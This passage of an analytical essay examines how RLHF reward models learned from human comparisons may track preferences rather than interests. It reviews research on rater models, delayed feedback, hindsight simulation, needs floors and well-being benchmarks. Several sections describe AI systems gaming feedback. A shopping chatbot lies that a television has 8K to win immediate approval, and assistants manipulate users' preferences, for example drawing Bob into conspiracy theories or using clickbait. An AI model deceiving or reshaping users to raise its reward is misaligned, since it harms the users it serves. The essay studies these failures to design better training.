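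*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of assumptions about human values. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that a person's moral values matter more than her tastes when they conflict. The first seems too obvious to mention, and programmers may well build in assumptions like it without noticing, for instance when they correct "obvious" errors in the data.

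This label covers two kinds of assumption. Some are factual, such as whether the shouting man is angry, and evidence like his blood pressure or his diary could help to test them. Others, such as whether moral values should outweigh tastes, can't be settled by more measurements. A developer who divides up the 1.39 will usually need both kinds.

Gorman and Armstrong also simulated a video recommender. Each simulated user has five numbers for what they enjoy and five for the tricks they fall for, such as cliffhangers. Users are less likely to finish a video the further it is from either set of numbers. They benefit only from videos that match what they enjoy, and a score of zero means they would have done just as well doing something else.

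A recommender that used all ten numbers to pick videos people would watch got its picks watched about 77% of the time, and its users scored about −2.4. One that picked the video each user would most enjoy got its picks watched only 46% of the time, but its users scored about +3. The modellers chose the scoring scale, so the sizes of these scores mean little. Enjoyment and tricks enter the formula for watching in exactly the same way, so swapping the two labels would change which recommender was good for users without changing any prediction about what they watch.

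Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is only about inferring goals from behaviour. A person's goals, like the lung specialist's, may still differ from their interests.

### Two selves with one record

A party guest who eats a whole bowl of crisps may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away, but the host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of people scrolling through videos or posts. The model assumes that the platform only wants its users to be happy, so any harm comes from misreading users and not from greed.

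In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self is hooked and goes straight on to the next one. If it isn't, the reflective self decides whether to leave. There is also a probability q after each item that the reflective self still wants more. While it does, each item is worth v on average. Time spent on the platform always costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The averages for a visit are then

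items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the visit that the reflective self wants. The second covers the time after that, when the user gets nothing from the items but can't stop. With v = 3 and W = 1, three different feeds give these results:

| | p | q | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting feed | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
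| Tempting feed | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Interesting feed made tempting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |

The first two users each view five items, but one benefits ten times as much as the other. In the third row, the platform has made the interesting feed harder to leave, which nearly triples use and cuts the benefit by nine tenths. If p rises past about 0.91, the benefit becomes negative and the reflective self stops visiting. A platform that tracked only viewing time would see use climb to almost 15 items and then suddenly drop to zero.

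The same thing could happen with comparisons. Suppose the woman picks A on impulse 60% of the time, and otherwise thinks it over, finds the two answers equally good and picks one at random. She then chooses A 80% of the time. But she would also choose A about 80% of the time if she picked it on impulse 69% of the time and favoured B by about two to one when she thought it over.

Kleinberg and colleagues also work out when the amount of use is a good guide. If no available item is very tempting and all items are worth about the same, the feed that people use most is close to the best one for them. Suppose p is never above 0.05, v is always between 2.9 and 3.1, and people stay for five items on the best feed. The most-used feed then gives users at most about 1.2 less than the best feed's benefit of about 10. Low temptation alone isn't enough, because people may also stay longer with content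 that is worth less, as when a series of instructional videos takes an hour to explain what a short video could explain in five minutes.

Both conditions are factual, but the model also depends on a value judgement, which Kleinberg and colleagues state openly. They count the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. That is reasonable for someone who wants to go to bed and can't put down the phone, but less convincing for someone who, out of snobbery, plans to spend every evening reading serious novels and then enjoys watching cartoons instead. Unless the reflective self also values the cartoons, the model gives that enjoyment no weight.

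### What raters are judging

Even a rater with no impulses could mislead a developer who misunderstands how she compares things. Researchers have studied this mostly in simple games, where people compare two short clips of a player's moves. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people prefer the clip with less "regret", meaning the one that is closer to the best possible play.

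Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so someone who compared totals would be indifferent. But the best possible total from the starting point is −5. The van can still achieve that after the first clip, so the regret is 0. After the second it can do no better than −9, so the regret is 4. Most people would presumably prefer the first clip.

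To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people the payoffs of a delivery game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. They scored each model with a prediction penalty like the one used to train a reward model. The average penalty was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the model based on totals, and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model's advantage was real but modest: it typically gave the choice people made a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the totals model. The researchers could measure this advantage only because they had set the payoffs themselves, which nobody can do for the value of having a sister.

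The choice of model can matter a lot in principle. If the reward for each step changes from −1 to +1, the totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount, so the model based on totals predicts the same comparisons. But the best strategy under the new reward is to drive around forever without delivering anything. Comparisons can't rule out the new reward if people judge by totals, but under the regret model the change would alter which clips people prefer.

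If people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by total reward, the training method learns the optimal advantage function instead of the reward function, according to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). The optimal advantage function measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. The paper also tries to explain why the mistaken assumption works so well in practice. In an experiment by Knox and colleagues, the regret and total-reward models both led to near-optimal play once they had enough data, so a wrong assumption about raters isn't always harmful.

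People's judgments also depend on how they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) kept a game's payoffs fixed and trained some participants to judge by total payoff and others by regret. Each group's choices moved towards the method it had learned. Rewording the question also shifted choices in some settings. Only the training on total payoff carried over to a new game, perhaps because judging by regret was tiring.

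Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that these differences largely disappear in most chat training, where raters compare single answers rather than long sequences of moves. A similar ambiguity remains in the quarrel, though. The woman may choose A because it is nicer to read, or because she expects it to leave her in a better position with her family. A developer who mistakes the first reason for the second will assume she made a forecast when she didn't. Even if she did make one, it could be wrong. The regret model assumes that people can usually recognise good play, which is easier when moving a van on a grid than when dealing with a sister.

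### Raters with different standards

Now suppose the 80% comes from a large group of paid workers. Four fifths of them judge answers by how comforting they are and choose A 95% of the time. The rest judge answers by how likely they are to mend the relationship and choose A 20% of the time. Together, the workers choose A 80% of the time, so the reward model learns a gap of 1.39.

That gap describes none of the workers, since it would be 2.94 for the first group alone and −1.39 for the second. It also depends on whom the company hired. With equal numbers from each group, the workers would choose A 57.5% of the time and the gap would shrink to 0.30, even though the answers and the woman were the same.

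A group can lack a consistent ranking even when every member has one. For example, three raters might compare A and B with a third answer, C, which suggests writing the sister a letter. The first ranks the answers A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two out of three then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. To match each of these results, the reward model would need a score gap of 0.69. But the gaps from A to B, B to C, and C back to A must add up to zero, and these add up to 2.08. The reward model fits the results best by giving all three answers the same score, although no rater is indifferent between any of them.

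Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which raters interpreted principles such as helpfulness differently, and others in which people overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm. A developer who records who made each comparison can detect such groups, but must still decide which group's standard to use for the woman. The number of raters in each group doesn't establish which standard fits her interests.

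### Assumptions that would divide the gap

There are several replies to all this, and each adds something to the comparisons. The table separates what they add.

| Reply | Factual assumption | Normative assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences are good evidence under the right conditions | She is choosing for her own benefit and knows the relevant facts | What it takes to be a good judge of one's own good |
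| Developers can subtract a bias that they know from other data | The bias affects her as much as it affected the people in the study | The influence is a bias and not part of her interest |
| Other evidence can separate interest from bias | Her reports are honest and accurate, or researchers can tell what is going on in her head | Which of her conflicting judgements counts |

The first reply is Daniel Hausman's. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he holds that people's preferences are good evidence of their welfare when they are choosing for their own benefit, are well informed and are good judges of what benefits them. If the woman's choices met these conditions, the bias term would be small, and the first split, which attributes all 1.39 to her interest, would be roughly right.

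This explains why comparisons work well for a spreadsheet formula and where they need more care. A paid worker isn't choosing for their own benefit, and the woman hasn't heard her sister's side. One could test her judgment on choices where almost everybody agrees on what is good for a person, such as whether she drinks enough water, but someone who is sensible about water may still judge badly about her family.

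Even under Hausman's conditions, a comparison is better evidence of which answer is better for her than of how much better it is. Almost everyone would take £11 over £10, so the gap in scores would be enormous even though the benefit is only £1. The same people might choose one job offer over another only 60% of the time, even though it would make them much happier for years.

The second, more ambitious reply is to estimate the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too little weight to the future. This avoids the theorem because the researchers specify beforehand what form the bias can take. A developer could also borrow an estimate of the bias from an experiment. The ratings in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations suggest that people would choose an affirming answer over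 a disapproving one about 59% of the time, a gap of 0.37. If all of that gap were bias, and it applied to the woman, 1.02 of her 1.39 would remain as a difference in interest, and A would still be better for her. For B to be better by 0.62, the bias alone would have to make her choose A more than seven times as often as B.

This doesn't show that A is better for her. Answer B doesn't condemn her as the disapproving chatbot did, and she may be unusually keen to hear that she was right. The more basic problem is that the experiment measured how much people like affirmation, not how much of that liking is a mistake. Enjoying reassurance after a family quarrel isn't a demonstrable error like overpaying for electricity, so calling the 0.37 a bias assumes a view about what is good for her.

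The third reply is to collect evidence other than choices. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they wanted to spend on a platform. In the earlier example, the user of the interesting feed would say she wanted five items and viewed five, while the user of the tempting feed would say she wanted two. A developer could then infer that p is 0 for the first feed and 0.75 for the second. Other possible signs of temptation are visits getting longer while fewer people visit, or people leaving as soon as they see a reminder to take a break. Asking raters again some weeks later would follow the same idea.

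Such evidence improves on comparisons alone because it makes some splits much less plausible than others, but it can't define benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a person who never opens an app spends no unwanted time on it, but might have enjoyed it. And when someone's survey answers conflict with her behavior, the developer has to decide which to believe.

Researchers could in principle also look inside the person. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and bets against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want his money and be relying on odds that favour her, or she may be in love with him, believe his confidence, and want him to win. She makes the same bet in both cases but reasons differently, so someone who could read her reasoning could tell which explanation was right. They would first have to know which pattern in her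 brain was an estimate of Bob's cards, which is a hard factual problem. If they found that she was in love, they would still have to ask whether losing money to flatter Bob was good for her.

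## Ways to make a reward model track interests

A developer can't tell from the woman's choices alone how much of the 1.39 gap between answers A and B reflects her interest. To learn more, the developer has to change which question raters answer, when they answer it, or how the reward model turns their answers into a score. Each change requires an assumption about what is good for her, and some of these assumptions are much easier to accept than others.

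### Asking which answer serves her

The simplest change is to ask raters "Which answer serves this person better?" instead of "Which answer do you prefer?" and leave the rest of training the same.

Asking both questions is more informative than asking only one. Suppose the woman prefers A 80% of the time but says that A serves her better only 60% of the time. The 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.41, so about 0.98 of the original 1.39 would come from things she doesn't count as benefits, such as the pleasure of hearing that she was right. This split is attractive because it comes from her rather than from the developer.

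Raters respond to wording, but perhaps not enough. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' driving game, people followed the intended standard much more closely when the researchers also displayed the relevant quantity, such as how far each clip fell short of the best possible play. The quarrel has no such figure to display, so raters would have only the wording to guide them.

Some raters may also have no settled view, whichever question they are asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give answers without holding an opinion, or form a preference on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Asking about interests may well produce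 more invented answers than asking about preferences, since raters can at least feel which answer they like. A developer could ask each question in two ways and keep only the judgements that agree, but this would favour raters with firm opinions, who can still be wrong about people they don't know.

The new question leaves "serves" undefined. One rater may think of comfort tonight and another of family ties. If the developer defines the word in the instructions, the labels measure how well answers fit that definition. Otherwise, the scores again depend on whom the data company hired. The method therefore assumes that raters' ideas of a person's good are roughly right on average. If the woman answers for herself, it assumes that she can judge her own good well at that moment, though the new question doesn't make her any less angry.

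### Waiting before asking

A developer could instead ask her again after her anger has passed and the advice has had some consequences. Suppose she sees both answers a week later and chooses A only 35% of the time. The gap between their scores is now the logarithm of 35/65, or −0.62, so B scores higher. Her later judgement must be free of bias for this new gap to measure her interest and for the drop of 2.01 from the original gap to measure her earlier bias.

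People are inconsistent over time even when nothing has happened in between. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes ten raters who judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had originally called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. Someone who chooses A 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, agrees with herself only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), even though her overall rate hasn't changed. A single reversal therefore means very little, but a fall from 80% to 35% over many judgements suggests that something has changed.

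The change may be a new bias. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their first preference was weak. If the woman acted on answer A, she may defend it a week later because she chose it. If she followed answer B and rang her sister, who hung up, she may blame the advice even if it was good and she was just unlucky. She has also seen the results of only one answer, so she is still guessing about the other. Assigning the two answers at random across a large group would reduce these problems, because luck would largely average out.

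Many users won't respond to a later survey, though. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a study of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. Only 439 (37.1%) completed the follow-up about a year later, and the researchers applied a statistical correction in case those who returned were unusual. Suppose that after a week, 35% of users favour answer A and the rest favour answer B. If half of those who favour A respond to the survey, but only a quarter of those who favour B do, the developer would find 52% in favour of A and wrongly conclude that most users prefer it in hindsight.

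### Simulating the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a rater who judges advice immediately relies on a forecast of its consequences, and the advice can distort that forecast. They propose simulating the consequences instead of waiting for them.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1, no purchase 0 and an unsuitable purchase −1. A chatbot falsely claims that one of the televisions has 8K, and the shopper is 90% convinced, so buying it seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Honest advice would lead to no purchase, worth 0, so immediate feedback favours the lie by 0.8. After the television arrives and the shopper sees that it lacks 8K, the purchase is worth −1, so feedback given then favours honesty by 1.

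Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has four steps:

1. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model works out what happens next, such as whether the item meets the shopper's requirement.
3. A judge who knows the outcome compares this interaction with another one.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons.

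In the main experiments, a single language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the shopper, the world and the judge, so the training labels came from a machine. Liang and colleagues then tested the results on 200 people, who were given a shopping requirement and a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

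| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Utility was −1 for an unsuitable item and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable item, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers returned the item.

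Participants at first rated the chatbots trained on immediate and hindsight feedback almost equally, although the one trained on hindsight feedback served them much better. This is good evidence that hindsight feedback reduces false promises, at least about televisions. It reduced sycophancy less. On a separate test, where lower scores mean less sycophancy, the underlying model scored 0.685 before this training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight feedback.

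The method is harder to apply to the quarrel because the simulator would have to predict how an unknown sister would react to a phone call, whereas it could check a television against a list of features. Liang and colleagues point out that developers can hide the chatbot's words from the simulator, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation. But a simulator that always predicted a forgiving sister would still train the chatbot to recommend phoning.

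The researchers also assigned participants their requirements, so what counted as a good result was settled in advance and nobody had to judge whether an 8K television would improve anyone's life. But in the example of the quarrel, someone has to decide whether being back in touch with her sister counts as success.

### Systems that produce the later approval

The mathematics behind hindsight simulation allows a chatbot to change what a person believes but treats the person's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If its developer trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than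 encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but sincerely satisfied because of the assistant's influence.

In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he became a believer. Showing him one is worth −100 by his present preferences and 100 by those he would have as a believer. If an AI system scores each moment by his preferences at the time, converting him becomes worthwhile from the third exposure onwards. If it uses only his final preferences, converting him is worthwhile from the first exposure, because once he believes, he approves of that one too.

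Asking the woman to judge a week later is similar to counting only her final preferences. Suppose the assistant spends that week telling her that her sister has always been selfish, and she then chooses A 90% of the time. The gap would be 2.20, and a developer who trusted later judgements would conclude that A was even better for her than her first choices suggested.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences count. They find that each one either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. The table applies six of the rules to the quarrel.

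| Whose judgement counts | In the quarrel | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at the start | What she thinks on the evening of the quarrel | Holds her to a view that she might have outgrown |
| Hers at the end | What she thinks a week later | Rewards the assistant for changing her mind by any means |
| Hers at each moment | What she thinks of each message as she reads it | Rewards influence that makes her easier to please |
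| Hers as it would have developed without the AI | What she would think after a week on her own | Gives no credit for helping her think better than she would have alone |
| One that the developer selects as correct | For instance, her view when calm and informed | Requires the developer to say which judgement is correct |
| Every judgement she might come to have | Advice that her angry self and her calm self both think better than none | May allow both A and B, or in other cases nothing at all |

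Carroll and colleagues group Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition with the rules that select one judgement as correct. They also consider whether training systems to plan less far ahead would help. A system that plans only one step ahead can't learn to influence somebody gradually over a month, but it may learn to use clickbait, which attracts attention immediately and loses users' trust later.

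One partial check would be to show answers A and B to people who have had similar quarrels but haven't used the assistant. If the assistant's users favour A much more than these people do, the assistant may have produced their approval of A. It may instead have taught them something true, and the difference between the groups doesn't show which happened.

Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how AI changes people's preferences instead of aligning it with the preferences people have now. They propose that the changes be coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in good information and protected from manipulation. These criteria seem reasonable, but an assistant that can change a person's preferences may also be able to change which ones she endorses.

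### Needs as a floor

An assistant might persuade the woman that she doesn't want her sister's company, but that wouldn't remove her need for close relationships. This is a reason to put needs into the reward directly. The developer keeps the score r from the comparisons and subtracts a penalty when an answer leaves a need below some minimum:

total score = r − w × max(0, floor − need level)

Here w is the weight of the penalty. Suppose researchers can measure how well she meets her need for relationships on a scale from 0 to 1, and they expect a level of 0.4 after answer A and 0.7 after answer B. If the developer sets the floor at 0.6, A falls short by 0.2 and B is above it. The penalty on A is therefore 0.2w. Once w exceeds about 6.9, the penalty is larger than A's lead of 1.39, and B ranks above A.

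With a floor of 0.5, the weight would have to exceed 13.9. With a floor of 0.4 or lower, no weight would be enough. Strong optimization makes these settings matter even more. With only A and B as options, a floor of 0.6 and a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the trained model gives A about 87% of the time at a weight of 6 and about 11% at a weight of 8.

It is hard to say which of these weights is reasonable, and whoever sets the weight and the floor decides which answer she gets. With a weight of 6.9, raising the need from 0 to 1 counts as much as odds of about 1,000 to 1 in her choices, and those choices provide no evidence of whether that is too much.

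The floor still has some advantages. The penalty is zero when every need is above the minimum, so preferences alone would rank two versions of a birthday speech. With a floor, the developer also expresses their judgement as a number, which other people can criticize more easily than the unspoken views of a thousand raters.

Human and Watkins (2022) call for "needs-aware" AI systems, which are designed, operated and evaluated with needs in mind. They want developers to distinguish a need from the things that satisfy it. They also suggest supplementing ordinary machine learning, which relies heavily on correlations, with analyses of what is necessary and what is sufficient for an outcome. They mention the computer scientist Judea Pearl's formulas for this.

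Pearl's approach can be applied to the quarrel using the earlier invented risks of a year-long rift, 30% after answer A and 10% after answer B. The sisters then stay on speaking terms 70% of the time after A and 90% after B. If B never causes a rift that A would have prevented, and chance decides who gets which answer, then

probability that B was necessary = (0.9 − 0.7) / 0.9 ≈ 0.22

probability that B would have been sufficient = (0.9 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 0.67

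Among women who received B and avoided a rift, 22% would have had one if they had received A. Among women who received A and had a rift, two thirds would have avoided it with B. These figures give more information about how much an answer mattered than a comparison does. But someone would first have to run an experiment to find the two risks, and would have to decide that avoiding a rift is the right outcome to measure.

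Human and Watkins acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of needs and few measures of whether people have satisfied them. In health care alone, the word "need" has at least five interpretations. An AI system that observes someone's behaviour may also infer a need that the person doesn't recognise.

Watkins and Human (2022) add in *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* that defining someone's needs gives power to whoever defines them, because saying that a person needs something suggests that no alternative will do. In their example, an AI system that decides what a patient needs has much more power than one that only lists treatment options. A developer who builds a floor into a reward model would have similar power over the advice the woman gets, without mentioning a need to her.

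### Written principles

With an AI judge, a developer can apply one idea of welfare to millions of comparisons at little cost. For example, OpenAI's commitment not to optimise for "non-beneficial time-on-site" is a reason not to reward long conversations for their length. But that commitment doesn't rank answers A and B, because they take about the same time to read, and someone still has to decide which hours benefit a user.

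Suppose that a developer gives an AI judge three invented principles:

- *Well-being.* Favour the answer that will leave the user better off in the coming months.
- *Reliance.* Don't encourage the user to depend on AI for support that other people could give.
- *Autonomy.* Leave decisions about the user's own life to the user.

The well-being principle probably favours B, if the judge expects the relationship to matter to her. The reliance principle may favour neither answer, since suggesting that she ring an old friend would fit it better than both. Autonomy could favour B because B leaves the verdict to her, or A because A gives her the verdict she asked for. If the developer doesn't say how to weigh the principles, the judge will weigh them however it learned to in its own training.

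*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "values-as-text" for approaches that describe values in ordinary language without committing to an account of what a value is, including constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec. The paper warns that vague principles fail in new situations, so developers have to keep patching them. One example is an AI moderator that bans members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. Vagueness also has a benefit, since a judge can apply "better off" differently to a contented hermit and to someone who misses her sister.

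A reward model may not follow its principles, even if they are good. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested, for instance, was neutral towards disempowering replies. The method therefore assumes that the principles correctly describe what is good for a person and that the judge interprets them as their writers intended.

### Asking people for their reasons

Developers could also get the principles from the user. Edelman and colleagues argue that a ranking can't show whether a preference comes from a value, an addiction, a fad or social pressure, because it leaves out the person's reasons. Someone who puts her career ahead of relationships gives the same ranking whether she does so out of personal ambition or fear of disappointing her parents.

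One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which would record what a person cares about, why, and how that connects to their other values. For example, an assistant that asks about a user's interest in health might learn that the user means vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. These models could also represent a change of values as an improvement that the person would endorse, whereas a preference ranking shows only that the order changed.

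The woman might say she chose A because her family has always called her difficult and for once she wants somebody to take her side. If so, an answer that acknowledges this history and then asks about her sister could suit her better than either A or B. If she says she always makes the first move and is tired of it, the same choice calls for different advice. A moral graph can combine many people's answers. It records people's stated values and their judgements about which value is wiser in a particular situation, so a judge could use the values that people tend to consider wiser.

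A developer would still need to decide what to ask. Edelman and colleagues point out that the number of possible comparisons is infinite. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer must already know that questions about telling the truth or keeping promises under pressure would reveal it. They use this to argue against relying on preferences alone, but it also means that an interview about values depends on the interviewer's theory of values.

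Edelman and colleagues want to avoid imposing one vision of a good life, but their thick models would still make a fairly mild normative assumption by restricting what counts as a value. The models would include what most people recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, and separate these from passing tastes. A bigger practical problem is that people may invent reasons as readily as they invent preferences, and an articulate excuse could persuade a judge more than an honest "I don't know". Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

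### A mode that users choose

Anderson and colleagues would give users a say over the objective itself. They want AI companies to offer at least one widely available mode designed for long-term well-being, which people could choose to use. Users would also choose a role for the assistant:

- A *concierge* does what the user asks.
- A *collaborator* thinks the problem through with the user.
- A *coach* challenges the user when it matters.

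When the coach disagrees with the user, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or change modes. A woman who selects the coach while calm is expressing a second-order preference about how the assistant should treat her when she is angry. The proposal assumes that this preference has more authority than what she asks for while angry.

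Letting users choose works well for people who recognise the problem in themselves, but it does little for those who don't, who may have the most to gain. Anderson and colleagues also concede that giving users a choice doesn't remove all paternalism, since default settings and labels can steer them. For example, calling one mode "well-being" makes the ordinary one sound unhealthy.

The developer still has to train the coach, and when results appear only after months, it is hard to tell which replies contributed to them. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues illustrate it with a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any given day, but weeks of such replies may keep the user from looking honestly at the situation.

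They suggest three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive. The first is a score for features of each reply that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would need to check that these features lead to better outcomes before using the score. Answer B would score well for perspective-taking even if the sisters got on badly afterwards.

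Another signal, which takes more resources to produce, comes from a model that predicts the final outcome from part of a conversation. Suppose the model puts the chance that the sisters will be on speaking terms in six months at 60%. The estimate rises to 65% after the assistant's first reply, falls to 62% after its second and reaches 70% after its third. The replies then score 5, −3 and 8 points, which add up to the total change of 10, so the assistant gains nothing by lowering the estimate and raising it again. Potential-based shaping uses differences like these to give feedback sooner without changing which behaviour is best in the long run. Someone still has to choose the outcome to predict, and if the predictions are poor, the assistant may learn phrases that raise the estimate without helping the sisters.

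The most expensive signal comes from comparing whole series of conversations by their outcomes, such as how much users regret them. Developers then don't have to work out how much each reply contributed to the outcome, but they need many follow-up surveys. Anderson and colleagues suggest that developers first use these surveys for evaluation, with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and train on the responses only if the surveys prove valid. Participation would be voluntary, and developers would collect as little information as possible.

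Detecting a small effect on life satisfaction could require a large sample. Suppose two versions of an assistant differ in their effect on life satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance, a developer would need about 6,300 responses for each version. If only 37% of users completed the follow-up, as in the Character.AI study, the developer would have to recruit about 17,000 people per version.

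Small effects like this are realistic. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial at several universities that measured students' well-being over a semester. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among students who had the AI intervention, and their sense of belonging also improved relative to the control group. The standardized coefficients were −0.03 for loneliness (p = 0.038) and 0.04 for belonging (p = 0.030). The trial shows that researchers can evaluate an AI system by its effects on well-being over several months. Training a system on such small effects would be much harder, and Anderson and colleagues propose a way to do it but report no experiment.

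### Benchmarks for well-being

A developer who can't wait for outcomes might score answers with a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing AI models. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) includes a rubric of weighted questions about a model's answer. Conciseness has a weight of 0.25, and references for factual claims have a weight of 0.5. Mentioning any principles of a given dimension of flourishing has a weight of 3, agreeing with at least half of those principles has a weight of 4, and agreeing with at least three quarters has a weight of 5. An answer that discusses the right principles can therefore outscore one that is short and practical.

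The rubric's weights express a view about good advice. It also gives credit, with a weight of 1, for strongly encouraging or persuading the user to act in line with the dimension, which someone who cares about autonomy might penalize. Other questions concern love, human dignity, responsible stewardship, and whether the answer takes account of spiritual life where relevant. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) is more open about its starting point, stating it in the title. Two people could agree on how an answer scores by a Christian standard and still disagree about whether a high-scoring answer is good for the user.

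One question in the 2025 rubric is whether the answer plausibly increases lasting subjective well-being. A judge who has only the text has to predict this, as did the experts who compared AI advice with replies from Reddit. To validate such a benchmark, researchers would need to show that people who receive high-scoring answers later do better by some independent measure. Without that evidence, a developer who trained on the benchmark might produce an assistant that talks fluently about flourishing without helping the people who use it.

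Benchmarks are easier to defend when they test only for extreme harm. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far chatbots reinforce parasocial attachment, a one-sided bond like a fan's with a celebrity. In its test conversations, the user has withdrawn from other people, depends almost entirely on the chatbot and treats it as one of the most important relationships in their life. These extremes are deliberate. Studies disagree about whether AI companions make people more or less lonely, but people on both sides should object to a chatbot that encourages this much isolation. Because it avoids contested cases, the benchmark also provides little evidence about ordinary ones, such as a woman with plenty of friends who asks for advice about her sister.

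### The methods compared

Developers can combine these methods because each affects a different part of training. For instance, developers could ask users some weeks later which answer served them better, and add a floor only for needs that nearly everyone accepts, such as physical safety. The combination would rely on the assumptions of every method it includes.

| Method | Evidence so far | What it assumes about a person's good |
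|---|---|---|
| Ask which answer serves the person better | Wording changes choices in some settings, in a driving game | Raters have roughly the right idea of what benefits someone |
| Ask again later | Raters often reverse themselves within days, and many users don't return | Later judgement is better than earlier judgement, and the AI system didn't produce it |
| Simulate the consequences | Better purchases and less regret among 200 shoppers with assigned requirements | The simulated judge recognises a good outcome |
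| Add a floor for needs | Arguments and invented examples | The floor, the weight and the list of needs are right |
| Use written principles | In use at major AI companies, but one preference model was neutral towards disempowering replies | The principles are right, and the judge understands them as intended |
| Ask for values and reasons | Mostly theoretical | What people say they value on reflection matters more than what they pick |
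| Offer a well-being mode | A proposal, plus small effects on students' well-being in a trial of a different AI intervention | A choice made in advance has more authority than a request made in the moment |
| Score answers with a well-being benchmark | Rubrics and tests for extreme dependence | The rubric's idea of flourishing is right, and the text of an answer shows whether it will help |

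## Whether the designer's values can be kept out

All the methods for making a reward model track interests rely on some assumption about what is good for a person. A sceptic can turn this into an argument against using any of them:

1. Nobody can discount a preference without a standard to judge it by.
2. People's comparisons of AI answers don't supply that standard.
3. So the designer of the AI system supplies it.
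4. It is wrong for a designer to impose such a standard on users.

The sceptic concludes that designers should train on people's preferences as they find them.

Discounting a preference requires a standard, but the standard can be modest. If a rater means to click on answer B and hits A, a developer can delete the click without a theory of welfare, relying only on what the rater was trying to do. Telling Lonnie that milk will upset his stomach assumes only that he would rather feel better. The standard becomes more controversial when a developer discounts choices that people make out of anger, habit or a value the developer doesn't share.

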